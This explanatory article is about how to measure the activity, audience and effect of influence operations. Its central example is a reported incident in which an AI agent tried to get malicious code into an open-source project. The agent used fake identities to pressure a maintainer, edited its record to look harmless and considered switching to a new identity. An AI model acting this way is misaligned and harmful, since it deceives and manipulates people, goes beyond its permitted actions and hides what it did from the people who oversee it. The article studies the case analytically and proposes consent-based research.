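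The number of accounts or messages measures an operation's activity. To measure its audience, investigators would have to count the real people who read or answered those messages, excluding accounts the operator controls. Even a large audience might already have agreed with the message, so to measure its effect, investigators would also have to compare the audience with similar people who did not see the message.

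In August 2026, AISI's *Incident Report* described a case from July in which an AI agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into an open-source project. Anyone can read such a project's code and propose changes, but a maintainer decides which changes to accept. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve its code.

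When someone challenged the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer recognised the code as malicious and refused to approve it.

The agent kept pressing after meeting resistance and made one source look like several people, two methods that often work in experiments. But it was trying to persuade a maintainer, whose role was to examine proposed changes. The maintainer could inspect the code and didn't have to rely on how many accounts supported it. Participants in an online survey usually have less time, less expertise and less reason to check what they hear.

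AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs in its test. Most were part of one sustained effort by a single agent, and some did not involve persuading anyone. The investigation found no evidence of real-world harm. AISI is unsure when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world and to what extent it believed it was in a fictional test.

The refusal is reassuring, but it is weak evidence of how often this kind of pressure would work, because a method that succeeded half the time would still fail on its first attempt half the time. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people being vigilant. Researchers could estimate a success rate by putting similar pressure on many maintainers who had agreed to take part, using harmless test projects. They could also compare the effect of one persistent account with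 that of several accounts that appear independent.
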